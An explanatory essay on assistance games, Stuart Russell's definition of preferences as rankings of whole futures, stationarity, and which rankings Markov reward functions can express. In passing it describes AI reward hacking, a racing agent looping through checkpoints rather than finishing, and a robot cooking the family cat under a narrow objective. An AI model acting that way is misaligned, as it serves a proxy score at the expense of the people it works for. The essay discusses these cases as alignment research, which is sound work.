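# Defining what a person wants as a ranking of entire possible futures

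## What assistance games assume about what people want

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing, at the start, what she wants. Both get the same payoff, but only the person knows how to calculate it, so the machine has to infer it from what she does. Researchers in artificial intelligence use these games to study how a helper should behave while it is still learning what its user wants. The best-known account for general readers is Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants developers to build AI this way instead of giving machines a fixed objective to pursue.

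Anyone who writes down an assistance game has to decide what sort of thing "what the person wants" is. Usually it is a ranking of whole futures, which is much more ambitious than a list of goals or a set of rules about what not to do. A whole future (a "trajectory" in the formal literature) is a complete course of events from now on, described in all the detail the person might care about. Here, "the whole-future convention" means the practice of identifying what someone wants with a preference ordering over such futures.

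### Preferences, orderings and utility

Russell uses pizza as a simpler example than entire futures. A person can have sausage, plain or pineapple. Between any two of these, she may prefer one or be indifferent, meaning that she would be equally happy with either. Together, these pairwise comparisons make up her preference ordering.

An ordering is complete if, for every pair of options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C, so someone who ranks sausage pizza above plain and plain above pineapple also ranks sausage above pineapple.

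People's preferences can be intransitive or incomplete. Russell imagines a customer who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage. Whatever pizza a robot serves her, she would rather have another. Russell responds that a robot can satisfy only the consistent part of her preferences. If she prefers any pizza to no pizza, for example, it can at least bring her one. Preferences are incomplete when they contain a preferential gap, which means that a person prefers neither of two options but isn't indifferent between them, because she has no settled view of how they compare. Such gaps may seem odd for pizza, but they are more plausible for a choice between two careers.

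A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. For the consistent customer, it could assign 3 to sausage, 2 to plain and 1 to pineapple. It could also assign 30, 20 and 1, because only the order matters. Given any two numbers, either they are equal or one is bigger, and "bigger than" is transitive. So a modeler who writes down a utility function assumes, even if unintentionally, that the options have a complete and transitive ordering.

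When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. Economists call this cardinal utility. For example, the customer might have to choose between plain pizza for certain and a coin flip between sausage and pineapple. If her utilities for sausage, plain and pineapple are 3, 2 and 1, the flip averages 2, exactly as good as plain. If they are 30, 20 and 1, the flip averages 15.5, so she prefers plain. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the mid-twentieth century that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, including transitivity, she chooses as if she were maximizing the expected value of a utility function. AI researchers took much of their idea of a rational agent from that result.

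### How the game runs

The simplest assistance game has one person and one machine, and it goes like this.

1. There is a payoff function with a blank in it. The blank is a parameter, usually written θ (theta), which says what the person cares about. She knows its value and the machine does not.
2. The machine starts with a prior belief, that is, a probability for each value θ might have.
3. The person acts. The machine sees what she did and updates its belief by Bayes' rule, shifting probability toward the values of θ that made her action more likely.
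4. The machine then does whatever has the highest expected payoff given its updated belief.
5. The two carry on in this way until the game ends, and both receive the payoff calculated with the true θ.

Assistance games are unusual in that the person and the robot share the same payoff. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell compares the setup with an employer trying to motivate an employee, and points out that the robot, unlike the employee, has no interests of its own. The person also has a reason to be informative, since a sensible person considers both how her action changes the world directly and how it changes what the robot will do next.

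### Paperclips and staples

In Russell's lecture slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The book calls them Harriet and Robbie. A paperclip is worth θ dollars to Harriet and a staple is worth 1 − θ, so one of each always comes to a dollar. Her true θ is 0.49, which makes a paperclip worth 49 cents and a staple 51. Robbie doesn't know θ and begins by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

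Harriet moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If Harriet were alone, she would make two staples, which are worth $1.02 to her. But Robbie sees what she makes, and he will make far more than she does.

| Harriet makes | Robbie answers with | Total value to Harriet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | $1.02 + $45.90 = $46.92 |
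| 1 of each | 50 of each | $1.00 + $50.00 = $51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | $0.98 + $44.10 = $45.08 |

So she makes one of each. The table assumes how Robbie will answer, but his answer depends on how he reads her move, and her move depends on how he will read it, which looks circular. Game theorists deal with this by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player would gain by changing theirs alone. Suppose Robbie does answer as in the table. Then making two staples leads to 92 staples in all, worth 92 × (1 − θ) dollars, while making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth $51 whatever θ is. The two moves are worth the same when θ is about 0.446. By symmetry, making one of each and making two paperclips are worth the same when θ is about 0.554. Harriet therefore makes two staples if she values a paperclip below 44.6 cents, two paperclips if she values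 it above 55.4 cents, and one of each in between.

Now check Robbie's side. If he sees one of each, he concludes that θ lies between 0.446 and 0.554, with an average of 0.5. Fifty of each is then worth $50 and ninety of either is worth $45 on average, so 50 of each is right. If he sees two staples, θ averages about 0.22, and 90 staples are worth about $70 to her. The strategies fit together, and Russell reports that this is the game's only equilibrium. (His book uses 45 and 55 cents, which fall just inside the same middle band.)

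Harriet has in effect used a code, from which Robbie learns a range for θ rather than the exact figure of 49 cents. The range is enough for him to choose among his three moves. If he had known θ from the start, she could have made two staples and he could still have made 50 of each, for a total of $51.02. The signal therefore costs her two cents and saves her about four dollars. An observer who assumed that Harriet was acting as if she were alone would not understand her move, because a person acting alone would choose one of each only if she valued the two items exactly equally.

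Robbie is uncertain which ordering Harriet has, but he is certain that she has one. Each value of θ between 0 and 1 determines how much every possible combination of paperclips and staples is worth to her, so every hypothesis he considers is a complete and transitive ordering of the outcomes. He doesn't consider the possibility that Harriet has a preferential gap between paperclips and staples.

### Three principles and two films

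Russell sums up his approach in three principles for designing beneficial machines. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized Russell's book for his newsletter, shows how each principle corresponds to part of the game. The person and the machine share the person's reward. The machine has a belief about that reward because only the person can see it, and it learns by assuming that the person acts to achieve a high reward.

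This leaves open what "preferences" covers, and Russell's answer is the fullest statement of the whole-future convention. He supposes that if you could watch two films, each showing a life you might lead in enough detail and breadth to amount to a virtual experience of it, you could say which life you prefer or that you are indifferent. He introduces this in his chapter on intelligence as a reasonable assumption about an adult human, and repeats it when he states the principles, where he uses it to define "preferences." Preferences in this sense cover "everything you might care about, arbitrarily far into the future."

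The test lets a viewer prefer the first film, prefer the second, or be indifferent. She cannot answer that she is unable to compare them, so the test assumes that preferences are complete. Russell assumes transitivity more loosely, when he remarks that an adult has "roughly consistent" preferences over future lives. The films also cover slightly less than he wants. A film of your own life would leave out what happens to your grandchildren after your death, and Russell says explicitly that preferences extend to other people's lives, including future ones. Presumably he means the word "breadth" to include such lives.

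Nobody will ever watch the films, so Russell uses hypothetical choices to reconcile them with the principle about behavior. He thinks it would probably be meaningless to say that a preference exists if it made no difference to any choice a person would make, actual or hypothetical. Choosing between the films is a hypothetical choice, and what a person does at the breakfast table is indirect evidence of how she would make it.

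Russell prefers the word "preferences" to "values" because "values" invites a misunderstanding. One essay objected that humanity has no single set of values for machines to align with. In a reply that Gardels published in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell answered that nobody he knows of in the field wants to install one. He proposes a separate model for each person to predict which life that person would prefer, and he does not try to resolve moral dilemmas.

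### From inverse reinforcement learning to the current models

Assistance games grew out of an attempt to understand how insects walk. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens, and the machine learns behavior that scores highly. Russell recalls realizing that he had this backwards for flies and cockroaches, because he already had the behavior and wanted to know what reward it was maximizing. He described this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. Economists had studied something similar under another name since the late 1970s. Russell considers Pieter Abbeel's work on model helicopters the most striking application. Copying an expert pilot's control movements works badly because conditions are never quite the same twice. Abbeel's algorithm instead infers the path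 the pilot is aiming for and flies it better than the pilot does.

Inverse reinforcement learning has two faults as a model of help. First, a machine that adopts the reward it infers from someone's morning routine will try to get coffee for itself, though this is easy to fix. The more serious fault is that the method assumes the person behaves as if nobody were watching. A surgeon teaching a student explains what she is doing and points out mistakes to avoid, and an algorithm that assumes she is operating alone cannot account for either.

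Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Abbeel and Russell addressed both faults in their 2016 paper "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", which gave assistance games their original name. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell called the paper's model the simplest base case of an assistance game. The model starts from a Markov decision process, the standard model of planning in AI, in which an agent takes actions that lead from one state of the world to another and collects a reward at each step. The paper adds a second player, the robot, which cannot see part of the reward. Hadfield-Menell said that, when this is done properly, the robot watches you wash your face and fetch coffee on the first day, and on the second day makes the coffee while you wash.

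The formalism has changed little since. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, define a game by its states, the actions open to each player, the probabilities of moving between states, a set of possible goal parameters θ, a shared reward R, a starting distribution and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The human and the robot try to maximize the expected value of

Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ), summed over time steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

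where s is the state and the two a's are the human's and the robot's actions. When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less. The states and actions carry a time index and θ does not: chance draws it once, at the start, and the human has that goal for the whole of the game.

The running example resembles the paperclip game. A human and a robot stack blocks into one of two target shapes. Two blocks are already stacked, and two more must be added. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side. The second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the human wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes she is ignoring it reasons that this move was certain under the first goal and had an even chance under the second. If its prior for the first goal was b, its new belief is 2b/(1 + b). Starting from b = 0.2, its new belief is one third, so it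 still thinks the second shape is more likely and puts its block on top. Whenever b is below one third, nothing the human can do will stop it from building the wrong shape. A robot that treats her move as a deliberate signal reasons that someone who wanted the second shape could just as easily have started on top. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean the first shape, and finishes that shape correctly from any starting belief.

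### What the book claims and what the models need

Russell's claim about people is easy to confuse with the assumptions of these models, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. The claim in *Human Compatible* covers entire lives and everything a person might care about, but it requires only rough consistency, and Russell qualifies it heavily. He calls the notion of a preference an idealization that fails to match reality in several ways. For example, nobody is born with the preferences of an adult. He adopts the idealization for the time being and promises to examine later what happens without it. He also says that the films passage may be stronger than he needs. If the aim is just to keep intelligent machines from causing a catastrophe, it is enough that people can recognize a catastrophic future when it is described to them.

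Lazarski and Fisac need only a human who wants one of two shapes and doesn't care where it stands or which way it faces, not one who can rank lives. Within that tiny world, the assumption that the human ranks entire futures holds exactly, because the formula gives a number to every possible course of play, which makes the ordering complete and transitive. The formula is also a sum of rewards over time, a further assumption that doesn't follow from having an ordering.

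Because the machine has to average over its uncertainty, the models need cardinal utility too, on a scale common to everyone it might be facing. Russell says of the paperclip game that only the ratio of the two prices matters. This is true of Harriet's own choices, but Robbie averages over possible Harriets, and his average depends on the stipulation that the prices always add up to a dollar. If Russell had fixed the price of paperclips at a dollar and let the price of staples vary, the same ratios would have given Robbie different expected values. The later *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) combines the cardinal utility of the games with the scope of the films. It describes human objectives as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures," where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability.

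Researchers have relaxed parts of the basic game to allow for several humans, humans who make mistakes, and humans who do not know their own preferences. Even the last version assumes that the person has preferences for the machine to find. Widening the set of hypotheses about those preferences has a similar limit. Russell considers a Harriet who values paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents at weekends. No single θ describes her, so Robbie's hypotheses exclude her from the start. A richer model could include her by using a separate value for each kind of day, but it would still assume that she has a definite payoff for every outcome.

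Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are first of all an analytical tool, and that the real game between people and future AI systems involves many humans and "non-stationary rewards", or changing goals. It is therefore reasonable to treat the fixed ordering as a simplification made for the sake of the mathematics. Russell's film test is harder to treat as a simplification, because it involves a claim about actual adults that could be false.

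Most critics of the convention dispute this assumption. Some philosophers deny that a person must either prefer one of two lives or be indifferent between them. Shah, who agrees with much of the book, asks whether a machine should serve preferences that it can predict will change, and whether it should side with the self that lives through an experience or the self that remembers it when the two want different things. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?* objects that there are far too many possible lives for anyone to take in, so a machine would have to simplify them first, with no obvious place to start. Other critics think that people care about how a future comes about, for instance whether they achieved it themselves, and doubt that a ranking of outcomes can reflect this.

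## How a ranking of futures becomes a reward function

The payoff formula in an assistance game adds up a discounted reward for each step, which *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes as the usual approach in reinforcement learning. But a person can have a complete and transitive ranking of whole futures that no such sum reproduces. Whether a sum can reproduce her ranking depends largely on what the model includes in the "state" of the world.

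### Trajectories and returns

In the formal models, a trajectory records a future as an alternating sequence of states and actions, beginning with the first state. A trajectory ordering ranks these records. If the ordering is complete and transitive and there are finitely many trajectories, a modeler can represent it by giving each trajectory τ a utility U(τ). This assigns values only to whole trajectories, not yet to individual steps.

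A Markov reward function works from the other end. It assigns a number R(s, a) to each step, using only the current state and action. The score of a trajectory, which researchers call its return, is then

G(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value.

Suppose a small world has 10 states and 4 actions. A Markov reward function for it is a list of 40 numbers, one for each action in each state. If every action has a predictable result, there are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, different 20-step trajectories from a given start. A person can rank these trajectories in any order, but the 40 numbers and a discount factor must determine the whole ranking. They can match the person's ranking only if it is highly structured.

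### Stationarity

Economists and AI researchers usually assume that a person's preferences are stationary, meaning that if two futures begin with the same event, she ranks them the same way she ranks what follows that event. For example, if she prefers dinner and then a film to the same dinner and then a concert, she also prefers a film to a concert. In general, for any event a and any continuations x and y, she prefers (a, x) to (a, y) exactly when she prefers x to y. As Russell puts it, she still has the same preference between the two futures once the shared event is over.

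The condition comes from the economist Tjalling Koopmans. His *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960) includes it in a short list of postulates about consumption over an infinite future. The paper shows that, for broad classes of consumption plans, these postulates imply impatience, a preference for having good things sooner.

Stationarity leads toward a sum because it lets a single number, the utility of the rest of the future, stand in for all its details. If a person likes two continuations equally well, stationarity requires her to like them equally well when event a comes first. So the utility of a followed by a continuation x can depend on x only through the utility of x, however long and detailed x is.

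That leaves open how this number combines with the first event. Here the theorem needs a second condition, that the way she trades off today against tomorrow doesn't depend on what happens after tomorrow. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repaired some technical faults in the original proof. They showed that the two conditions, along with some technical ones about continuity and the distant future, let a modeler choose the utilities so that

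U(a, x) = u(a) + ρU(x)

with the same ρ, between 0 and 1, for every event. Applying the same rule to x, and then to what follows the first event in x, gives u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …, which is a discounted sum of rewards.

Russell accepts that stationarity sounds reasonable but denies that rationality requires it, partly because it rules out changes in a person's preferences over time. He compares two sequences of scores, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 and 0, 0, 40, 0, 0. The first is better if a person goes by the sum, and the second if she goes by the maximum. The table also shows how the sequences compare when both begin with an extra event worth 40.

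| Sequence | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 0, 0, 40, 0, 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 40, then 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 90 | 40 |
| 40, then 0, 0, 40, 0, 0 | 80 | 40 |

The person who adds still prefers the steady sequence. The person who goes by the maximum at first prefers the sequence with the peak, but becomes indifferent because both longer sequences peak at 40, so her preferences violate stationarity. They are still complete and transitive, since every sequence gets exactly one number, and she can handle uncertainty by choosing whatever gives the highest expected peak. Her preferences may be unusual, but it's hard to find an inconsistency in them.

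People also seem to violate stationarity in practice. Someone may prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Removing the first hundred days, which both options share, turns the first choice into the second. Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity the most critical empirical condition in the model, and say that violations of it led economists to develop alternatives such as hyperbolic discounting. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, a guide to the theory, calls it the most debatable of the postulates. Additive utility seems to be popular mainly because it makes the mathematics easier. In a survey of more general models, the economists Becker and Boyd write that it dominated research on economic dynamics because it simplified the work, and that researchers set aside the question of whether it was plausible.

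### The two holidays

A much smaller example shows that a sensible ranking may have no Markov reward function. Suppose a woman will take two holidays, each by the sea or in the mountains. She prefers one of each, in either order, to two of the same kind.

Suppose each kind of holiday has a fixed reward, S for the sea and M for the mountains, and that the second holiday counts at a discount γ greater than zero. She prefers sea then mountains to sea twice, so

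S + γM > S + γS, which means that M > S.

She also prefers mountains then sea to mountains twice, so

M + γS > M + γM, which means that S > M.

No two numbers can satisfy both. Changing γ doesn't help, because it cancels out. Giving the second year its own pair of rewards doesn't help either, because the first-year reward cancels in each comparison and leaves the same contradiction between the second-year rewards. Stationarity gives the result without arithmetic, since removing the shared sea holiday from the first comparison means she must prefer the mountains, while removing the shared mountain holiday from the second means she must prefer the sea.

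The problem is with the model rather than her taste. The value of her second holiday depends on her first, which the state doesn't record. Adding where she went last to the state fixes this. The reward function can then give 1 for a second holiday of a different kind from the first, and 0 for any other holiday. The mixed trips each score γ and the repeated trips score 0, which matches her ranking. This reward function is still Markov because the current state includes where she went last.

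The same remedy works for the person who ranks futures by their highest score. The state includes the highest score so far, and each step's reward is the amount by which that step raises it. The steady sequence then earns 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the sequence with the peak earns 0, 0, 40, 0, 0. Without discounting, these rewards sum to 10 and 40, the highest scores in the two sequences.

With enough memory, the method works for any utility over whole futures. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, write the general rule as

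r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

Here h is everything that has happened so far, t is the next step, and h·t is the history with that step added. The reward for a step is the change it makes to the utility of the history. When the rewards are added up over a whole future, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the complete history minus that of the empty history, which can be set to zero.

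Including the whole history in the state makes the number of states grow quickly. After ten holidays there are 1,024 possible records of sea and mountains. If the woman cares only about how many of each she has had, 11 states are enough, but a modeler has to know that about her to use them. A machine that treats every history as a separate state will rarely see the same one twice, so it has little chance to apply what it has learned.

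This matters in an assistance game because the designer usually chooses the states before the machine knows anything about the person. If the states leave out last year's holiday, no value of θ describes the woman, just as none described the Harriet whose prices changed at weekends. More serious concerns, such as keeping promises or fair shares, also lead a person to judge a step by what came before it.

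### Which rankings a reward function can express

The holiday example has the same structure as a proof in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). In the paper's setup, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob, and can communicate it only through a reward function. She might define the task by listing the acceptable policies (a policy is a rule that gives an action for each state), by ranking policies, or by ranking trajectories of a fixed length. Ranking trajectories allows instructions such as reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a subgoal in under twenty.

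"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that for each kind of task it considers, there are cases that no Markov reward function captures. In one example with two states and two actions, Alice wants Bob to take a different action in each state. Two policies do this, but any reward function that makes both of them optimal also makes it optimal to take the same action in both states, whatever the discount factor. A more familiar case is an agent on a grid that must pick a direction and always move that way, when the state includes only its position.

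The same paper also shows that designers can check whether any reward function fits a ranking of trajectories. The return is a sum of rewards with known weights, so each instruction "this trajectory is better than that one" becomes a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method, can then either find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or establish that none exist, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Applied to the holiday preferences, it would quickly show that no reward function fits.

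To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward function, and the proportion with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose their goals at random, so these proportions don't estimate how often human goals fail to fit, but the experiments do show that the failures go well beyond a few contrived examples.

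They also show that some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. Alice therefore has to know where Bob will be working, which matters for any assistant meant to work in more than one place.

Bowling and colleagues, whose team includes Abel and Dabney, then asked exactly which preferences a reward function can express. They examined the "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who proposed that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. They define a goal as a preference ordering over lotteries of histories, where each history can have any finite length. This is close to the whole-future convention. It removes one of the 2021 counterexamples, in which Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he never reaches, because two policies that always produce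 the same history are equally good if goals concern only histories.

They prove that a Markov reward function exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's: completeness, transitivity and two conditions on lotteries, independence and continuity. The fifth, "temporal γ-indifference", is new. In terms of utility, it requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories A and B multiplies the difference between them by a fixed amount:

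u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The multiplier γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on t, but not on A or B. Suppose γ(t) is 1 and a coin flip will decide which of two holidays a person gets. One of the holidays will start with a day's delay at the airport. The axiom requires that she not mind which one has the delay, even if she greatly prefers one of the holidays.

If B is the empty history, with a utility of zero, then u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A), where u(t) is the reward for t. Applying the same equation to A, and so on to the end of the history, makes the history's utility a discounted sum of rewards. The holiday preferences fail the fifth axiom because having a sea holiday first makes the mountains better than the sea, while having a mountain holiday first makes the mountains worse, and the multiplier γ(t) can't produce both without being negative in one case, which the axiom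 rules out.

The fifth axiom is nearly the same as stationarity. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) had already used a "memoryless" axiom, which amounts to Koopmans's condition applied to lotteries. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the first four axioms, the memoryless axiom is equivalent to theirs if γ(t) may also be greater than 1. So for a person who satisfies the first four, stationarity yields a reward and a multiplier for each step. For example, an event that halves the importance of everything after it has a multiplier of 0.5. A plain sum of rewards needs a further axiom, additivity. Stationarity also doesn't guarantee the same γ at every step, which the usual assistance-game formula assumes. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that a rational person could have preferences that don't fit a fixed discount.

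Bowling and colleagues present the axioms as the conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds, without claiming to vindicate or refute it. To the objection that real people violate such axioms, they reply that a goal is distinct from the behavior of someone pursuing it. That reply is fair when people make mistakes, but it doesn't cover the woman with the holidays, who has made none. Their answer does help with her case by allowing a designer to define rewards over a richer state than the agent observes. This repair is compatible with Abel and colleagues' impossibility result, which took the environment and its states as given.

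### Alternatives to a single step reward

Some researchers would rather change the language in which the designer states the goal. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares several such languages, using an ordering just like the holiday one, in which the two mixed patterns tie for best and the two repeated patterns tie for worst. Markov rewards can't express this ordering, but reward machines can, because they have a few internal states that change as events occur and so can record the last holiday. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the agent eventually reaches A", can express it too, but the paper also gives an ordering that Markov rewards can express and linear temporal logic can't. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends both reward machines and linear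 temporal logic for preferences that extend over time, as part of a broader case against treating human values as a utility function.

Another option is to keep simple step rewards but use more than one. If one reward counts sea holidays, another counts mountain holidays, and a plan must score at least 1 on both, only the mixed plans pass. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any given set of deterministic policies, some collection of Markov rewards can pick out that set. It leaves rankings of trajectories to future work, and Bowling and colleagues point out that the extra expressive power requires violating at least one of their axioms.

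*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also argues from the five axioms that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals under which any two options can be compared. A reward function can therefore misrepresent a person by leaving out distinctions she makes between histories or by adding comparisons she doesn't make.

### Whole trajectories and short clips

Researchers often train a reward function by asking people to compare examples of behavior. People can compare complete trajectories or short segments, and the two kinds of comparison may provide different information.

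People's answers are usually modeled with the Bradley–Terry model. If d is the return of the first example minus the return of the second, the person prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). This probability is 50% when the returns are equal and about 88% when the first return is higher by 2. If people have Markov rewards and judge each example by adding up only the rewards in it, clips and complete trajectories both provide evidence about the same step rewards, and clips are the better choice because they take less time to watch.

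A machine can learn the wrong thing from a person's choice between two clips if the person considers what happens after the clips end. For example, two clips might show a taxi on its way to an airport. In the first, it speeds down a road that turns out to be a dead end, collecting rewards of 6 in the clip and nothing afterwards. In the second, it waits at a junction on the correct route, collecting 2 in the clip and 10 afterwards. A passenger who knows the roads prefers the second. A machine that is built to assume she added up only the rewards within each clip will learn that waiting at junctions is good in itself. If she had compared the complete trips, which total 6 and 12, she would have made the same choice and the machine would have interpreted it correctly.

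A clip can also hide what makes the behavior bad. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, mention a racing agent that learned to collect points by circling through checkpoints forever instead of finishing the race. A ten-second clip of this could look like good driving. However, there is some evidence that people respond to the larger pattern. Abel and colleagues cite work by MacGlashan and others, who found that the rewards people give an agent tend to depend on its entire policy, not just its current state.

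Complete trajectories don't fix a model whose states leave out too much, however. Asked about single holidays, the woman may truthfully say that she likes the sea and the mountains equally, but that answer doesn't reveal her taste for variety. Asked about complete pairs, she will choose the mixed one every time. But if a machine fits fixed rewards to an equal number of each of her two comparisons, the best fit sets S equal to M. The fitted model then represents her as indifferent among all four plans and predicts even odds for choices she always makes the same way. The one advantage of the longer examples is that somebody who checks the model against her answers can see this mismatch and look for what the state leaves out.

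Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask for comparisons of complete trajectories because they worry that standard models of human preference may be wrong about how people compare segments. In their method, a person writes a rough reward function, and the machine learns a correction from comparisons between the behavior that function produces and the behavior of a safer reference policy. The correction is a number for each step, so the repaired function is still Markov. On benchmarks where agents exploit badly written rewards, the method matched or beat the alternatives tested and needed far fewer comparisons to find good behavior. But the answers in those experiments came from the Bradley–Terry model, not people, so the results can't show whether people answer more reliably when they see the whole trajectory.

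## The case for ranking whole futures

The passenger who compared two clips of a taxi was judging partly by what she expected to happen after they ended. Russell makes a similar point about careers, and it is his main reason for defining preferences over whole futures. In his example, a counselor asks Alice, who is about to graduate from high school, whether she would rather be a librarian or a coal miner. Alice isn't sure, because she doesn't know how she would react to coal dust or book dust, hasn't worked out how to make the best of either career, and can't tell whether the local mine will stay open.

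A person can have a firm ranking of lives without a fixed ranking of job titles, because a title like "librarian" or "coal miner" covers a huge number of possible lives. Suppose Alice's utilities are 8 for life as a miner if the mine stays open, 6 for life as a librarian, and 2 for life as a miner if the mine closes. If the mine has a 20% chance of closing, mining averages 6.8 and she should choose it. If the chance is 50%, mining averages 5 and she should choose the library. News about the coal market that raised the chance from 20% to 50% would therefore change which job she should choose without changing her preferences.

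Russell therefore treats such choices as indirect evidence of Alice's preferences, which are between lives described so fully that she has nothing left to guess or work out. A machine that took choices at face value would conclude that the Go champion Lee Sedol wanted to lose to the program AlphaGo, because he played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat. A machine could also know something about a person's preferences that she doesn't. Russell has deliberately never tasted durian, a fruit that some people love and others compare to sewage. He thinks there is already a fact about whether he would like it, and that comparing his DNA with that of durian lovers and haters might help reveal it.

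Alice's hesitation is thus poor evidence of a preferential gap, because ignorance explains it just as well. That leaves open whether she would still hesitate if she knew everything about both lives. Russell says that "in many cases" a clear preference would emerge well before the films of the two lives were complete. For the remaining cases he relies on the comparison with durian, which I think is weaker than it first appears.

 

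Someone tasting a durian reacts to one thing, but choosing between two lives may mean weighing the friendships in one against the achievements in the other. Alice could know exactly how she would react to every part of both lives and still have no view about which is better overall.

### What a narrower objective leaves out

Russell also tells a story about a domestic robot looking after hungry children while their parent works late. The refrigerator is empty, and the robot cooks the family cat because it understands the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value.

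Suppose, for example, that the robot scores 10 points for feeding the children and loses a point for every dollar it spends. An $8 takeaway scores 2, while cooking the cat costs nothing and scores 10. Leaving the cat out of the objective has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, even though the designer never decided it was worthless. A weight of 5 wouldn't be enough, because cooking the cat would still score 5 against the takeaway's 2. The robot will prefer the takeaway only if the cat's weight is above 8. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports Russell's more general argument that nobody can include every goal, exception and caveat in a reward function and weight them all correctly. The problem gets worse as robots become more capable, because they can find more things to sacrifice for a higher score.

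If a person's preferences are over whole futures, they cover the cat's fate and everything else she might care about. This is a strong reason to give preferences a wide scope. It isn't a reason to think they are complete, since someone could care about every detail of the future and still have no preference between many pairs of futures.

A wide definition also doesn't put the cat into the robot's model. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* reports that a robot in an assistance game will generally avoid changing features of the world when it doesn't know their value to the person. This caution protects the cat only if the robot's model includes the cat as something that might matter to the owner. Otherwise, the robot has no reason to ask about it.

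### Preferences that nobody calculates

People don't go through life calculating utilities, and some critics think this counts against the approach. Russell replies that they are confusing a rational choice with one way of reaching it. Expected utility, he says, is "a purely external description of a rational entity." He imagines a cyclist going downhill without brakes, who can hit one concrete wall at ten miles per hour or another, farther down, at twenty. She chooses the first without doing any arithmetic. Suppose her chances of no injury, a minor injury and a serious injury are 50%, 40% and 10% at the lower speed, and 10%, 40% and 50% at the higher one. Choosing the first wall moves 40 percentage points from serious injury to no injury, so it has the higher expected utility on any scale that puts no injury above a serious one.

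The reply deals with the complaint about arithmetic, but an external description still has to fit the person it describes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides a utility function only for someone whose preferences are complete, so it can't be a reason to believe that a person's preferences are complete. The cyclist's choice is also unusually easy, because the slower crash is less likely to exceed any given level of injury, and Alice's two careers are unlikely to compare so neatly.

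Russell concedes that people's behavior doesn't fit such a ranking. They can't find the right moves in chess, let alone in life, and he blames the difficulty of the decisions rather than their preferences. Because the ranking doesn't describe what people actually do, it must be connected to them in some other way, so he ties preferences to hypothetical choices as well as actual ones.

The tie to choice rules out wishes that could never affect anything, and it also gives a machine plenty of evidence about what people want. In "If We Succeed", Russell counts inaction, requests, permissions and even artifacts as evidence from behavior. His book imagines an alien who visits Earth while everyone is away on holiday. The alien could infer from the carpets that people like soft, warm floors, and from the vases in the middle of tables that people don't want the vases to break. A machine would still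 have to interpret the evidence. If it sees an official taking bribes to pay for his children's university education, it should learn that he badly wants them to be educated, and look for a way to help that doesn't hurt anyone else.

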